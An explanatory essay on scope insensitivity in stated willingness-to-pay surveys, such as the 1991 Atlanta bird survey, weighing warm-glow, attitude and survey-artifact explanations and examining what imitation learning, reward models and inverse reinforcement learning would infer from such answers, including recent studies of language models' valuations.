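# How imitation learning and preference inference treat warm-glow and outcome-valuation data

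## Valuations that ignore scale and the methods that learn from them

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the amount people would pay for something to change little when its quantity changes a lot. In the standard example, a 1991 survey, economists asked separate groups of shoppers what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), which reprints their 1992 monograph, gives the full account of the survey.

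Developers train AI systems on records of what people write, choose and do, which can include answers like these. Some training methods use these records to estimate what people value. A system trained on the bird answers might treat 200,000 deaths as hardly worse than 2,000, depending on the training method and on what the shoppers meant by their $80.

### The bird survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. US law makes those responsible for a spill pay for the harm to natural resources. In the same year a federal appeals court extended these damages to nonuse value that can be measured reliably. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes nonuse value as the value people attach to a thing merely because it exists. A person in Georgia who will never see an Alaskan seabird may still mind its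 death. Market prices don't reflect that concern, so economists ask people about it in surveys, a method called contingent valuation.

Exxon expected the government to base a damage claim on such a survey. It hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine whether the method was accurate. Their test assumed that if saving birds is worth something, people should offer more to save more of them. William Desvousges, the lead author, recalls in the preface to the reprint that he had expected the method to pass.

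The team recruited 1,205 adults in two shopping malls in and near Atlanta, well outside the region where the birds fly, and randomly gave each one of three questionnaires. All three described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die, and a proposed federal rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds that died each year, which they also gave as a share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. The share was "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. Respondents had no way of knowing that other versions existed.

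The survey explained that oil companies would pass the cost of the nets on to consumers through higher prices. It then asked for the largest yearly amount that the respondent's household "would agree to pay" in this way, rather than for a donation. The phrase "willing to pay" had confused people in pretests, but economists still call the answer willingness to pay. The term means the most a person would give up to obtain something, as stated in a survey or shown by a purchase.

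About 29 percent of the answers dropped out of the main analysis. Some respondents gave no figure, some wrote zero in protest at the question, and some named implausibly large sums. Among the 855 answers that remained, the results looked like this:

| Birds saved each year | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $187 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $132 | 286 |
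| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $166 | 281 |

Individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so a gap of $8 between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Tests comparing the full distributions of answers found no difference between the groups. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted statistical models that accounted for respondents' age, hunting and attitudes. One, a logarithmic model that fitted the data less well than the linear one, estimated a mean of $123 for 200,000 birds and about $80 for the smaller numbers, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The survey may therefore have missed some sensitivity to scale. Even on that estimate, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean by only about half.

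The survey had a large effect on environmental economics. In 1993, a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration cited it and said that surveys of nonuse value should have to pass a "scope test", in which separate samples value different amounts of the same good. Most surveys pass. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) cites a review of 22 studies in which four found no sensitivity to scope and two had mixed results. But any reliable increase in value is enough to pass, however small. In one example from the essay *Scope Insensitivity*, the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water rose by a factor of 600, while willingness to pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

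### What a flat answer leaves open

A person's willingness to pay for the nets is a different quantity from how much the person values the birds' survival. The latter is an outcome value, meaning how much someone values a state of the world, whoever brings it about. It is usually written V(n) for n birds or n human lives saved. For several reasons, we cannot read V(n) straight off the survey and conclude that these shoppers thought 200,000 living birds worth only a tenth more than 2,000.

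One lies in the design, because no respondent compared saving 200,000 birds with saving 2,000. Each saw only one number, with the percentage to help judge how large it was. The flat line appears only when an analyst compares the three groups.

A stated sum is also a less direct measure of value than it seems. Heberlein and colleagues point out that economists traditionally define a good's value as the money a person will give up to get it, whereas a survey answer is only a stated intention to pay. Considerations other than value can shape that intention. In pretests of the bird questionnaire, many people estimated what the nets would probably cost instead of what the birds were worth to them, and others talked about their usual charitable gifts or their fair share of the cost. The team added wording to discourage this, but a respondent who still reasoned that way would name much the same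 sum for any number of birds, however much the birds mattered to them.

Suppose the average answer consists of a fixed $79.92, unrelated to the number of birds, plus about four thousandths of a cent per bird. The second part comes to 8 cents for 2,000 birds, 81 cents for 20,000 and $8.08 for 200,000. The totals are $80.00, $80.73 and $88.00, which match the survey's means to well within their margin of error, even though the part that reflects the birds grows in exact proportion to their number. The three means also fit the assumption that there is no fixed part and the whole answer reflects the birds, in which case V(n) really is almost flat.

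Common sense doesn't rule out the flat V(n) either. Even 200,000 birds were only about 2 percent of the region's waterfowl, and Desvousges and colleagues concede that people's preferences might hardly vary over so small a range. They say their experiment does not determine why the answers failed to rise, and others have since offered competing explanations.

### Warm glow

One candidate for the fixed part comes from the economics of charity. Early economists assumed that donors care about what a charity produces. In an example from Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, a donor benefits from knowing that children in need receive help. On that assumption, the donor doesn't care who pays for the help.

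Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that people also give for other reasons, including social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the wish for a "warm glow". The theory's central assumption is that donors are not indifferent between their own gift and an equal gift from someone else. They care both that the good exists and that they helped to provide it. Warm glow is the value a person gets from their own act of giving or helping, apart from what it achieves.

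Someone who cooks a meal for a sick neighbour may arrive to find that another friend has already brought one. If the cook cared only about the neighbour being fed, the cook has lost only some time. Many people would still feel a little disappointed, and that disappointment is a rough measure of the warm glow they missed.

Economists write the idea down by giving a donor's wellbeing three ingredients:

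U = U(x, G, g), where G = g + everyone else's gifts.

Here x is what the donor spends on private consumption, G is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and g is the donor's own gift. The donor's gift enters twice, as part of G and separately as g. The separate g drops out for a pure altruist, who values a dollar given by a stranger as much as a dollar of their own giving. If the donor's only motive is warm glow, G drops out and the state of the cause makes no difference to them. Andreoni's impure altruist has both motives.

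Outcome value corresponds to G and warm glow to g. A donor's warm glow may well depend on the size of the gift, or simply on having given something, and not on how many birds the gift saves. Applying this to the Atlanta survey takes an extra step, because respondents made no gift and only said that they would pay higher prices. If saying so produced a good feeling, and the feeling was the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, it could account for a large fixed part of their answers.

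### How a machine learns from answers and choices

The methods that train AI systems on human behaviour differ in what they take in and in what they produce.

Imitation learning trains a model on situations paired with what people said or did in them, so that it responds to a new situation as a person would. Language models begin this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. An imitator trained on the bird survey would receive the questionnaires and the sums that people wrote on them. Given a questionnaire about 20,000 birds, it should then produce sums with a median near $25 and a mean near $78. Its training rewards it for matching the answers and doesn't require it to work out what the birds were worth to the respondents.

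Preference inference estimates what people value from what they say or do. Because nobody can observe values directly, it needs an assumption about how values produce behaviour. This assumption, called the observation model, is a rule that links a person's values to their answers or choices, including any errors. In the bird survey, a simple observation model is that each person states V(n) in dollars, plus or minus a random error. Another is that each person states a fixed sum plus a small amount per bird. These are the two accounts in the arithmetic above, and an analyst will infer a very different V(n) depending on which one they adopt.

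Desvousges and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their own field. After nine months with the data, they were convinced that respondents had taken the task seriously and had approached it in different ways, only some of which related to value in the economist's sense. They wrote that no technique then available for analysing such surveys included a model of how people answer the question.

Preference inference in machine learning usually aims at a reward function, which is a numerical score for states, actions or both that an agent is taken to maximize. The most common version in the training of language models is the reward model. Its input is a collection of comparisons, in which people saw two options (often two replies to the same question) and picked the better one. Its output is a score r for any single option, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that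 score highly. The usual observation model is that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that scores one point higher than its rival wins about 73 percent of the time. Under this rule, people sometimes pick the lower-scoring option by mistake, but less often as the gap widens. The Atlanta survey contains no such comparisons because each respondent saw only one version.

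Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behavior rather than from their stated judgments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a machine works out how to act. IRL starts with a record of what someone did over a sequence of situations. The record might cover a year in which a person gave to some appeals, ignored others, and stopped giving to one after a foundation took over its funding. IRL also needs a description of what each available action would have led to and an observation model, such as the assumption that people mostly choose the best action open to them. From these inputs, it produces a reward function under which the observed behavior would be sensible.

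A reward function can represent both motives in Andreoni's theory because it can score states as well as actions. A score for the state in which 200,000 birds are alive represents outcome value, while a score for the act of paying represents warm glow. IRL may still divide the reward between the two incorrectly, because several reward functions can fit the same choices. The division matters once a machine acts on the inferred reward. A machine rewarded for the birds' survival should look for the cheapest way to keep them alive, regardless of who does it, whereas one rewarded for the act of paying could arrange many small payments that save hardly any birds.

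This raises two questions about any learner that learns only from human answers and choices. Does it learn outcome values that ignore scale, so that V(200,000) is close to V(2,000)? And can it distinguish how much a person values their own act of helping from how much they value the outcome?

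## Three readings of the same answers: warm glow, attitude and survey artifact

What a learner can recover from the bird survey depends on what the respondents' sums measure, which economists and psychologists have argued over since the 1980s. Three explanations have drawn most of the attention, and each can be written as a simple equation for the sum a respondent names.

On the warm-glow reading, people pay largely for the satisfaction of helping:

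answer = w + V(n).

Here w is the person's warm glow in dollars, which is the same for any number of birds and much larger than V(n).

On the attitude reading, a stated sum expresses how strongly someone feels about an issue, translated into dollars:

answer = d × A.

A is the strength of the person's feeling about a typical case, such as one bird coated in oil. The multiplier d is the number of dollars this person uses to express one unit of feeling. The formula does not include the number of birds.

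On the survey-artifact reading, people do care about quantity, but the survey fails to convey it or distorts their answers:

answer = V(m) + e.

Here m is the number of birds the respondent understood or believed the programme would save, which may be far from the n on the questionnaire. The term e is whatever the question's format adds to or subtracts from the answer.

Any of these three readings can explain the flat line from Atlanta. If w is large, V(n) is only a small part of each answer. If people were expressing attitudes, their answers contain no information about V(n). If they misjudged n, V(n) could rise steeply and the answers could still stay flat.

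### Warm glow as a fixed sum

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people who answer such surveys are buying "moral satisfaction", which they equated with Andreoni's warm glow. Their evidence came from a short telephone survey around Vancouver. One group of residents said what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, which included parks, clean air, waste disposal and preparation for disasters. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that part should go to rescue equipment and personnel. Another group began with disaster preparedness, and a last group valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. These were the mean answers, with medians in brackets:

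| Good | Began with all services | Began with disaster preparedness | Valued rescue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

Each group offered a similar amount for whatever it valued first, although the goods ranged from a whole environmental programme to some rescue equipment. But offers for the rescue equipment averaged $123 on its own and $14 as part of the full package. Researchers call these results embedding effects, because the smaller good is embedded in the larger one. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying to feel they had contributed to a good cause, and that a small cause produced that feeling about as well as a large one.

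Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, finds the fall from $123 to $14 in the same table unsurprising, because someone who has just paid for a large package has less money left and less need of each part. Only the first answer from each group tests sensitivity to scale. He argues that, when giving that answer, people who had heard about "environmental services" had little reason to picture the full disaster programme described to the next group. Disaster preparedness and rescue equipment are easier to compare, and people did offer more for the larger good, with a median of $50 against $25. However, with only 66 to 78 people in each group, the medians did not differ significantly.

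Kahneman and Knetsch also asked people directly how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and the causes with high ratings tended to attract the largest sums. In a bigger survey, reported in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between average satisfaction and average willingness to pay across 19 public issues. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

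Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, objected that a correlation between averages need not hold for individuals. Suppose nine people out of ten offer $10 to every cause, however satisfying they find it. The tenth offers $200 to the causes that most people find satisfying and nothing to the rest. The average offer is $29 for satisfying causes and $9 for the others, so it tracks satisfaction closely, although satisfaction doesn't affect what nine of the ten people offer.

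Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, replied that researchers can check for this by putting each person's answers on a common scale, so that a few large sums don't dominate. They were satisfied that the problem did not affect their own later data. But in their main survey of public issues, each participant answered only one type of question, so the survey can't show whether the people who expected the most satisfaction also offered the most money.

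Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, accepts Andreoni's theory but doubts that it explains insensitivity to scale. If a programme that protects 1,000 grizzly bears gives a person the same glow as one that protects 500, subtracting one answer from the other cancels w and leaves V(1,000) − V(500). Anyone who cares about the additional bears will therefore offer more for the larger programme. Bishop concludes that warm glow would lead to equal answers only if a large share of respondents cared about their own giving and hardly at all about the bears.

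The same subtraction limits what warm glow can explain in Atlanta. The means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds differed by $8, with a 95 percent margin of error of about $29 either way. On the warm-glow reading, respondents valued the additional 198,000 birds at no more than about $37 a year on average. A large w could account for the $80 that people offered to save 2,000 birds, but if they had cared strongly about the number of birds, the difference between the means would still have shown it.

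Bishop suspects that many critics of these surveys are using a looser idea than Andreoni's theory, in which respondents enjoy feeling generous at no cost because nobody will collect the money. Bishop asks why, in that case, the first Vancouver group offered so little when they reached disaster preparedness, since offering more would have given them more good feeling for free. Embedding also occurs when no good cause is involved. In one experiment, people spent real money on restaurant vouchers for a main course or a dessert. In another, by Clark and Friesen, people bought orange juice, alone or bundled with stationery and a disposable camera. In both, a good's value depended on whether people priced it alone or within a bundle. The effect disappeared when Clark and Friesen had the goods go to charities instead, which is the opposite of what a warm-glow explanation would suggest. These experiments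 concern the value of a good inside a package, so they are more relevant to the Vancouver survey than to the Atlanta one.

The form of payment also matters. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the question framed the payment as a tax. This is some reason to expect a smaller w in surveys like the one in Atlanta, where people agreed to higher prices instead of making a gift.

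Carson and Bishop both hold that money paid for warm glow is as good a sign of economic value as any other payment. A government weighing costs against benefits may therefore not need to separate w from V(n), but anyone who wants to know how much people value the birds themselves must separate them.

### Attitudes expressed in dollars

By 1999 Kahneman had moved from moral satisfaction to a broader account, in which people like or dislike things with varying intensity and show it in smiles, votes, ratings and donations. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who state a sum are also expressing this attitude, not working out what a given quantity is worth to them.

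Their main evidence is the survey by Kahneman and Ritov, who recruited 1,441 visitors at a science museum in San Francisco. They had the visitors read short headlines about 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said how much they would contribute to a proposed remedy. Others rated their political support for it, the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, or the importance of the problem. Each visitor answered only one of these questions. When Kahneman and Ritov ranked the issues by average response, willingness to pay correlated 0.84 with political support and 0.76 with importance. They estimated that even two samples that both answered in dollars would correlate at only about 0.87, so the different questions produced nearly the same order.

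Satisfaction ratings predicted the sums, but political support for government action predicted them equally well, and expressing support requires no gift. The people who rated importance didn't read about any remedy. This weakens the satisfaction ratings as evidence for warm glow. A shared reaction to the problem seems to drive all four responses, and the pleasure of giving may be just one expression of it.

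Kahneman and colleagues propose that quantity has so little effect on people's answers because they judge a group by a typical member, or prototype. A story about oil ponds probably calls up an image of one exhausted, trapped bird. That image and the feeling it provokes are much the same whether the story mentions 2,000 deaths or 200,000. People judge unpleasant experiences in a similar way. When they rate a painful medical procedure as a whole, they go largely by how bad a typical moment was and give little weight to how long it lasted.

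If a typical case determines the answer, people could offer more money for part of a group than for the whole. Kahneman and Ritov tested this by showing some visitors a headline about pollution that threatened reptiles on the Mexican coast, and others the same headline with "sea turtles" or "lizards" in place of "reptiles". Another set of headlines described a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, in general, among the young or among the old. As they had predicted, people offered more for the appealing part (turtles, young patients) than for the whole. A person who valued only outcomes should offer at least as much to protect all the reptiles as to protect the turtles alone.

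The equation needs a personal scale, d, apparently because some people name larger sums than others whatever the issue. These differences between people accounted for 46 percent of the variation in stated sums, while differences between the 37 issues accounted for only 4 percent. For ratings of importance, people accounted for 26 percent and issues for 16 percent. Kahneman and colleagues compare the dollar answers to experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. Listeners tend to agree that one tone is twice as loud as another, but some use larger numbers throughout, and nobody takes this to mean that they hear the tones as louder. In the same way, one respondent's $80 and another's $8 might express equal concern.

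Carson doubts that people's sums are so arbitrary. In many surveys, richer respondents and committed environmentalists offer more, as they should if the sums are meaningful. He also cites an analysis of 616 cases in which researchers had estimated the value of roughly the same good both from surveys and from people's behaviour, such as what they spent on travel to a park. The two kinds of estimate had a correlation of at least 0.83. However, those were goods that people use, unlike the birds in the oil ponds and most of the museum's 37 issues.

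The attitude equation leaves out n, which is too strong as a general claim. In other work, Kahneman and Ritov told people how far a species' population had declined in a nature preserve, and varied both the species and the size of the decline. People responded to the size of the decline, but they added it to the appeal of the species, so the gap between popular and unpopular animals stayed about the same whether the decline was small or large. The gap would have widened if people had multiplied a value per animal by the number of animals. Kahneman and colleagues expect size to have no effect only when respondents can't tell whether a number is large, and they think this is true of 20,000 or 200,000 birds when respondents see only one of those numbers.

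Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, compared several explanations over 11 experiments. In one, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved had no effect on willingness to pay. They also tested whether respondents mistake the question for a charity appeal, in which case the programme's overall size would hardly matter to them. Baron (1997) describes the method in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*. Participants learned that the programme's size was fixed and that it would go ahead if more than half of them were willing to pay their share of the cost, but their answers became no more sensitive to quantity.

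The experiments also counted against warm glow, and against the idea that people set aside a limited budget for each kind of cause. The results best supported prominence, the explanation that people pay attention to the type of good but not its quantity. This is close to the attitude reading, but without a claim about emotion. One experiment also supported the idea that people think only of the good presented to them and forget others of the same type.

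Baron's case against warm glow rests partly on ratings. If the pleasure of giving made people ignore quantity, they should pay attention to it when they only rate a problem's importance, but Kahneman and Ritov found that they did not. People also neglect quantity when they buy things for themselves. In a study of car safety devices that Baron cites, they offered only about 20 percent more for three times the reduction in injury risk. These findings show that people can ignore quantity without any warm glow, but the dollar answers could still include a fixed sum for helping, added to a judgment that already ignored quantity.

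### Faults in the survey

Defenders of contingent valuation agree that some surveys produce flat answers, but they blame the surveys. Carson lists several ways respondents can end up valuing something other than what the researcher intended. They may treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, or judge it by a different measure from the researcher's. They may also doubt that a programme will deliver its stated benefits, especially if those benefits are large. In one survey, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 percent of them, probably because they found the full plan implausible. In the notation above, m was smaller than n, and the gap grew with the size of the programme.

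The bird questionnaire is open to the objection about measures. The true shares of the region's waterfowl, about 0.02, 0.2 and 2.4 percent, differed as much as the numbers of birds did. But the questionnaire's wording put the two smaller shares below 1 percent and the largest at about 2 percent. A respondent who relied on that wording would see almost no difference between the two smaller programmes, and would see the largest as covering a few birds in every hundred. The mean answers fit that pattern, since they did not rise between the two smaller programmes and rose slightly for the largest.

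Carson tested for such a rise using averages that left out the most extreme answers. He found that willingness to pay rose from a base of about $47 by about $8.50 for each percentage point of the population saved, a statistically significant increase. He still concedes that the survey counts as evidence of insensitivity.

Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their reasoning with an interviewer present. The means, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122. Carson found that two very large answers caused the dip in the middle, and without them the means rose steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. Answering more carefully may therefore lead people to give some weight to the number of birds. But the groups had only about 30 people each, and a hundredfold increase in birds still raised the mean by less than two thirds.

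A better test is to rewrite a survey and see whether the answers change. Carson describes a pilot survey in which people offered no more for full information about toxins in sport fish than for partial information. After the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand, respondents offered more for full information. Something similar happened in a study of air pollution. These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim by Kahneman and colleagues that insensitivity is inevitable in surveys that vary only the quantity of a good.

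Carson also lists more than 30 studies since 1984 in which separate groups gave significantly different sums for different amounts of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value came from people who would never use the good. The list refutes the idea that survey answers never respond to scale, but Carson compiled it from studies with positive results, so it doesn't show how often studies pass. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) reports results from a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues, in which 27 of the 59 studies of nonuse value (46 percent) failed a test between separate groups, as did 7 of the 11 studies of forests. The 46 percent failure rate is well above that in the older review of 22 studies.

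Exxon sponsored one of the surveys that pass, which asked about wilderness in the western United States. People offered an average of $29 to protect a single area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $79, less than three times as much, to protect all 57 areas.

Chung, at the London School of Economics, tried to improve the way a survey conveys size. Participants viewed the Amazon rainforest for nine minutes, either through a virtual reality headset or in a video on a tablet. At the end, a satellite view zoomed to show the area that each of two conservation programmes would protect, one covering 20 percent of the forest and the other 50 percent. After some exclusions, Chung analysed the answers of 246 people, most of them students. Between the smaller programme and the larger one, the average offer rose from £6.27 to £10.49 with video and from £7.20 to £12.76 with virtual reality.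 The elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the offer for each 1 percent rise in the area protected, was 0.58 for video and 0.59 for virtual reality. An elasticity of 0 would mean that offers did not change with the area, and 1 would mean that they grew in proportion to it.

These responses are much steeper than those in the bird survey, but they don't show that better pictures were the cause. Every participant valued both programmes, so each could see that one was larger, and no group answered from a written description alone. The study is more informative about belief in the survey. Among those who used the headset, people who rated the survey as highly realistic offered about £8 more for the larger programme, while those with the lowest ratings offered only about £1.40 more, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people who believed in the survey took its quantities more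 seriously, as the artifact reading would suggest. But Chung did not control who found the survey realistic, so those people may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Observations that would separate the readings

A study could isolate warm glow by changing who pays while keeping the number of birds fixed. Bishop describes two such cases as thought experiments. In the first, the donor cannot give, but someone else gives the same amount, so the bears receive the same protection. The amount the donor would pay for this is outcome value. In the second, the donor gives but someone else withdraws an equal gift, so any amount the donor would pay is warm glow, because the bears gain nothing. A large amount in the second case would be strong evidence for w, and the other two equations give no reason to expect one. Researchers have run similar experiments with real donations.

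The strongest evidence for the attitude reading would be results in which changing the image changes the sums while the quantity stays fixed or even shrinks. The turtle result comes close, but the artifact reading could still explain it if respondents doubted that a programme for reptiles in general would do as much for turtles as one devoted to them. Asking respondents what they expected each programme to achieve would help to show which reading is right. Sums that look flat against n should rise when plotted against these expectations if the artifact reading is correct, and stay flat if the attitude reading is.

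All three readings can be true of the same person. Someone in the Atlanta mall could picture a single oiled bird, feel good about agreeing to help, and doubt that nets would save close to 200,000 birds. Kahneman and Ritov treat attitude and warm glow as two descriptions of the same thing, because a person with a favourable attitude to a cause enjoys contributing to it. Attitude and warm glow are still separate in the equations, because w is a fixed sum the person would really give up, while d is a scale that could be five times larger or smaller without changing what the person feels.

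Chung's study offers a hint about which of these is at work, because half of the participants made binding donations from their own money and the other half only imagined doing so. In the video condition, the real offers averaged £2.27 for the smaller programme and £3.56 for the larger, while the hypothetical offers averaged £10.34 and £17.53, between four and five times as much. If imagined giving simply added a free good feeling of fixed size, it would have raised both figures by about the same number of pounds. The difference therefore looks more like a change in d than an increase in w, but each participant named both sums, and some may have set the second in proportion to the first.

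## What a model trained to imitate the answers learns

When a model is trained to imitate answers to the bird survey, its output is compared only with the sums people wrote down. Those sums are the same whether they reflect warm glow, an attitude or a fault in the questionnaire, so the model can learn to reproduce them whichever explanation is correct.

### What imitation fits

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. When the text is the bird questionnaire, the relevant continuations are the sums a respondent might write. Training raises the probability of the sums people wrote and lowers the probability of the others.

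Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, set out this target formally. Let x be a question, y an answer, and f_i(y | x) the probability that person i gives answer y to question x. The training data mix the answers of many people:

f(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) × f_i(y | x).

The sum runs over all the people, and g(i | x) is the probability that an answer to question x in the data comes from person i. Training looks for the model h with the lowest cross-entropy, averaged over questions:

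H = −Σ f(y | x) × log h(y | x).

This sum runs over all possible answers. Cross-entropy penalizes giving low probability to answers that occur, and it is lowest when h equals f.

Suppose half the respondents write $25, a quarter write $10 and a quarter write $200. A model that gives the three sums those probabilities has a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits. A model that puts 80 percent on $25 and 10 percent on each of the others does worse, at 1.82 bits, even though $25 is the most common answer. With enough data and capacity, an imitator therefore reproduces the whole spread of answers.

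Neither formula contains a term for V(n) or for warm glow. Shoppers with a large warm glow and shoppers whose V(n) is almost flat can write the same amounts. If they do, the same training on either group's answers produces the same model. This is also true of shoppers who express attitudes or misread the number of birds.

The readings matter once someone uses the model's answers as outcome values. On the warm-glow reading, each answer overstates V(n) by w, but the difference between two answers still equals the difference in outcome value. On the attitude reading, neither the answers nor their differences measure outcome value. On the artifact reading, the answers are distorted values for some other number of birds, and a better survey would produce a more useful model. In all three cases, the model could still predict the next shopper's answer very well.

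The readings predict different answers to other questions, such as how much a person would pay to have a stranger fund the nets. The Atlanta data include no answers to that question, so an imitator's reply would depend on its other training data.

Researchers already train models to imitate people this way. *Centaur*, described in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned (trained further) on people's behaviour in experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised psychological models. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work by Brand and colleagues on willingness to pay, in which unmodified GPT models often gave product features values that were inaccurate or had the wrong sign. Fine-tuning on people's choices within a product category corrected the sign and approximate size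 of these values. Fine-tuning a model on the bird survey should likewise bring it closer to the shoppers' answers, and so make it less sensitive to the number of birds.

### Using the answers to allocate money

A power curve gives a compact description of what such a model would learn. Fitted to the three means of $80, $78 and $88, it is approximately

answer = $67 × n^0.02.

The exponent is an elasticity, like the figures of nearly 0.6 in Chung's rainforest survey. An exponent of 0.02 means that doubling the number of birds raises the answer by about 1.4 percent. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on three noisy averages, but even using the higher estimate of $123 for 200,000 birds would raise the exponent only to about 0.09.

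The value per bird therefore collapses as the programme grows. The last column below multiplies it by a million households:

| Birds saved each year | Mean answer | Value per bird, one household | Value per bird, a million households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents | $40,000 |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents | $3,900 |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents | $440 |

Suppose a planner for a million households asks the model about each project separately and treats its answers as the value of the outcomes. The planner can afford either one project that saves 200,000 birds or two that save 2,000 each. The two small projects appear to be worth $160 million together and the large one $88 million, so the planner chooses the small ones and saves 4,000 birds instead of 200,000. An applicant could also split the large project into a hundred small ones, which would raise its apparent value from $88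 million to $8 billion without saving any more birds.

This planner is wrong however the answers are interpreted. If they consist mostly of warm glow, the planner has counted a separate glow for each project, though perhaps no household is giving anything. If V(n) really is almost flat, the two small projects together save 4,000 birds, which is worth about $80 per household, still less than $88. Adding up answers to questions asked in isolation causes the error even when each answer is a true outcome value.

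### Whether the model must copy the insensitivity

An imitator trained only on the bird survey has to copy its flat answers. Language models learn from far more text, including arithmetic, charity evaluations that compare the cost of saving a life, and essays that criticise people for ignoring scale.

Imitators can sometimes outperform the people they imitate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could outplay every player in the transcripts. The improvement came from sampling the model's moves at a low "temperature", a setting that controls randomness. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks its most probable output, which works like a majority vote among the players.

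Abreu and colleagues tested the same idea with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Even when each expert had only a fifth of the facts right, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. At a temperature of 1, which reproduces the full spread of answers, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

The vote worked because the experts made different mistakes. In Atlanta, the median answer was $25 for every number of birds, so whatever kept the answers flat affected all three groups. Taking the most common answer would remove a stray $1,550 answer but would not make the answers rise with the number of birds.

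A model can also do better by drawing on different people for different questions. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two sources a and b, this requires the average of

(quality of a − quality of b) × (share of a − share of b)

to be positive across the test questions. The better source on a question should, on the whole, also be the one that supplies more of the answers to it. Lawyers write more than other people about law, for instance, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes about law will mostly imitate lawyers.

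Suppose some writers value birds at a constant 4 cents each. They would answer $8,000 for 200,000 birds, whereas survey respondents answer about $88. If these writers supply 1 percent of the answers to consumer surveys, an imitator's typical reply to a survey will stay near $88. If they supply 90 percent of the figures in cost-effectiveness reports, its typical reply to a prompt resembling such a report will be $8,000. The same model contains both patterns, and which one appears depends on the prompt. Unfortunately, ordinary respondents supply most of the answers to survey questions.

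An early informal test showed the flat pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, was asked what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day of work a week. It suggested the same share for every problem that affected more than a quarter of the workforce. Asking for reasoning did not remove this insensitivity, but putting all the questions in one chat did. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found a similar contrast in newer models' ratings of how it would feel to win or lose money. The ratings barely changed with the amount when each amount was judged alone, but were nearly proportional to it when the amounts were judged together.

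Other features of the prompt also affect how much a model's choices depend on the amounts at stake. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some people to save others. When the dilemma came as text, LLaMA 3.2 90B chose the sacrifice about 10 percent of the time if ten people would die for each one saved, and about 60 percent of the time if the ratio was reversed. When similar dilemmas came as images, many models' responses hardly changed with the numbers. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3 model valued gambling gains almost in proportion to their size when it reasoned before answering. When a prompt told it to act afraid, the value it assigned rose more slowly than the amount.

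Details unrelated to quantity can have large effects on a model's valuations. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers willingness to pay from models' choices between hotel rooms. A longer description of the same harbour view almost doubled the inferred value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) report that a model's stated sum for preserving ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked for the answer in billions or trillions. That would happen if the model produced a plausible-looking number and took the unit from the question. The result resembles the attitude reading, in which the dollar amount depends on an arbitrary scale.

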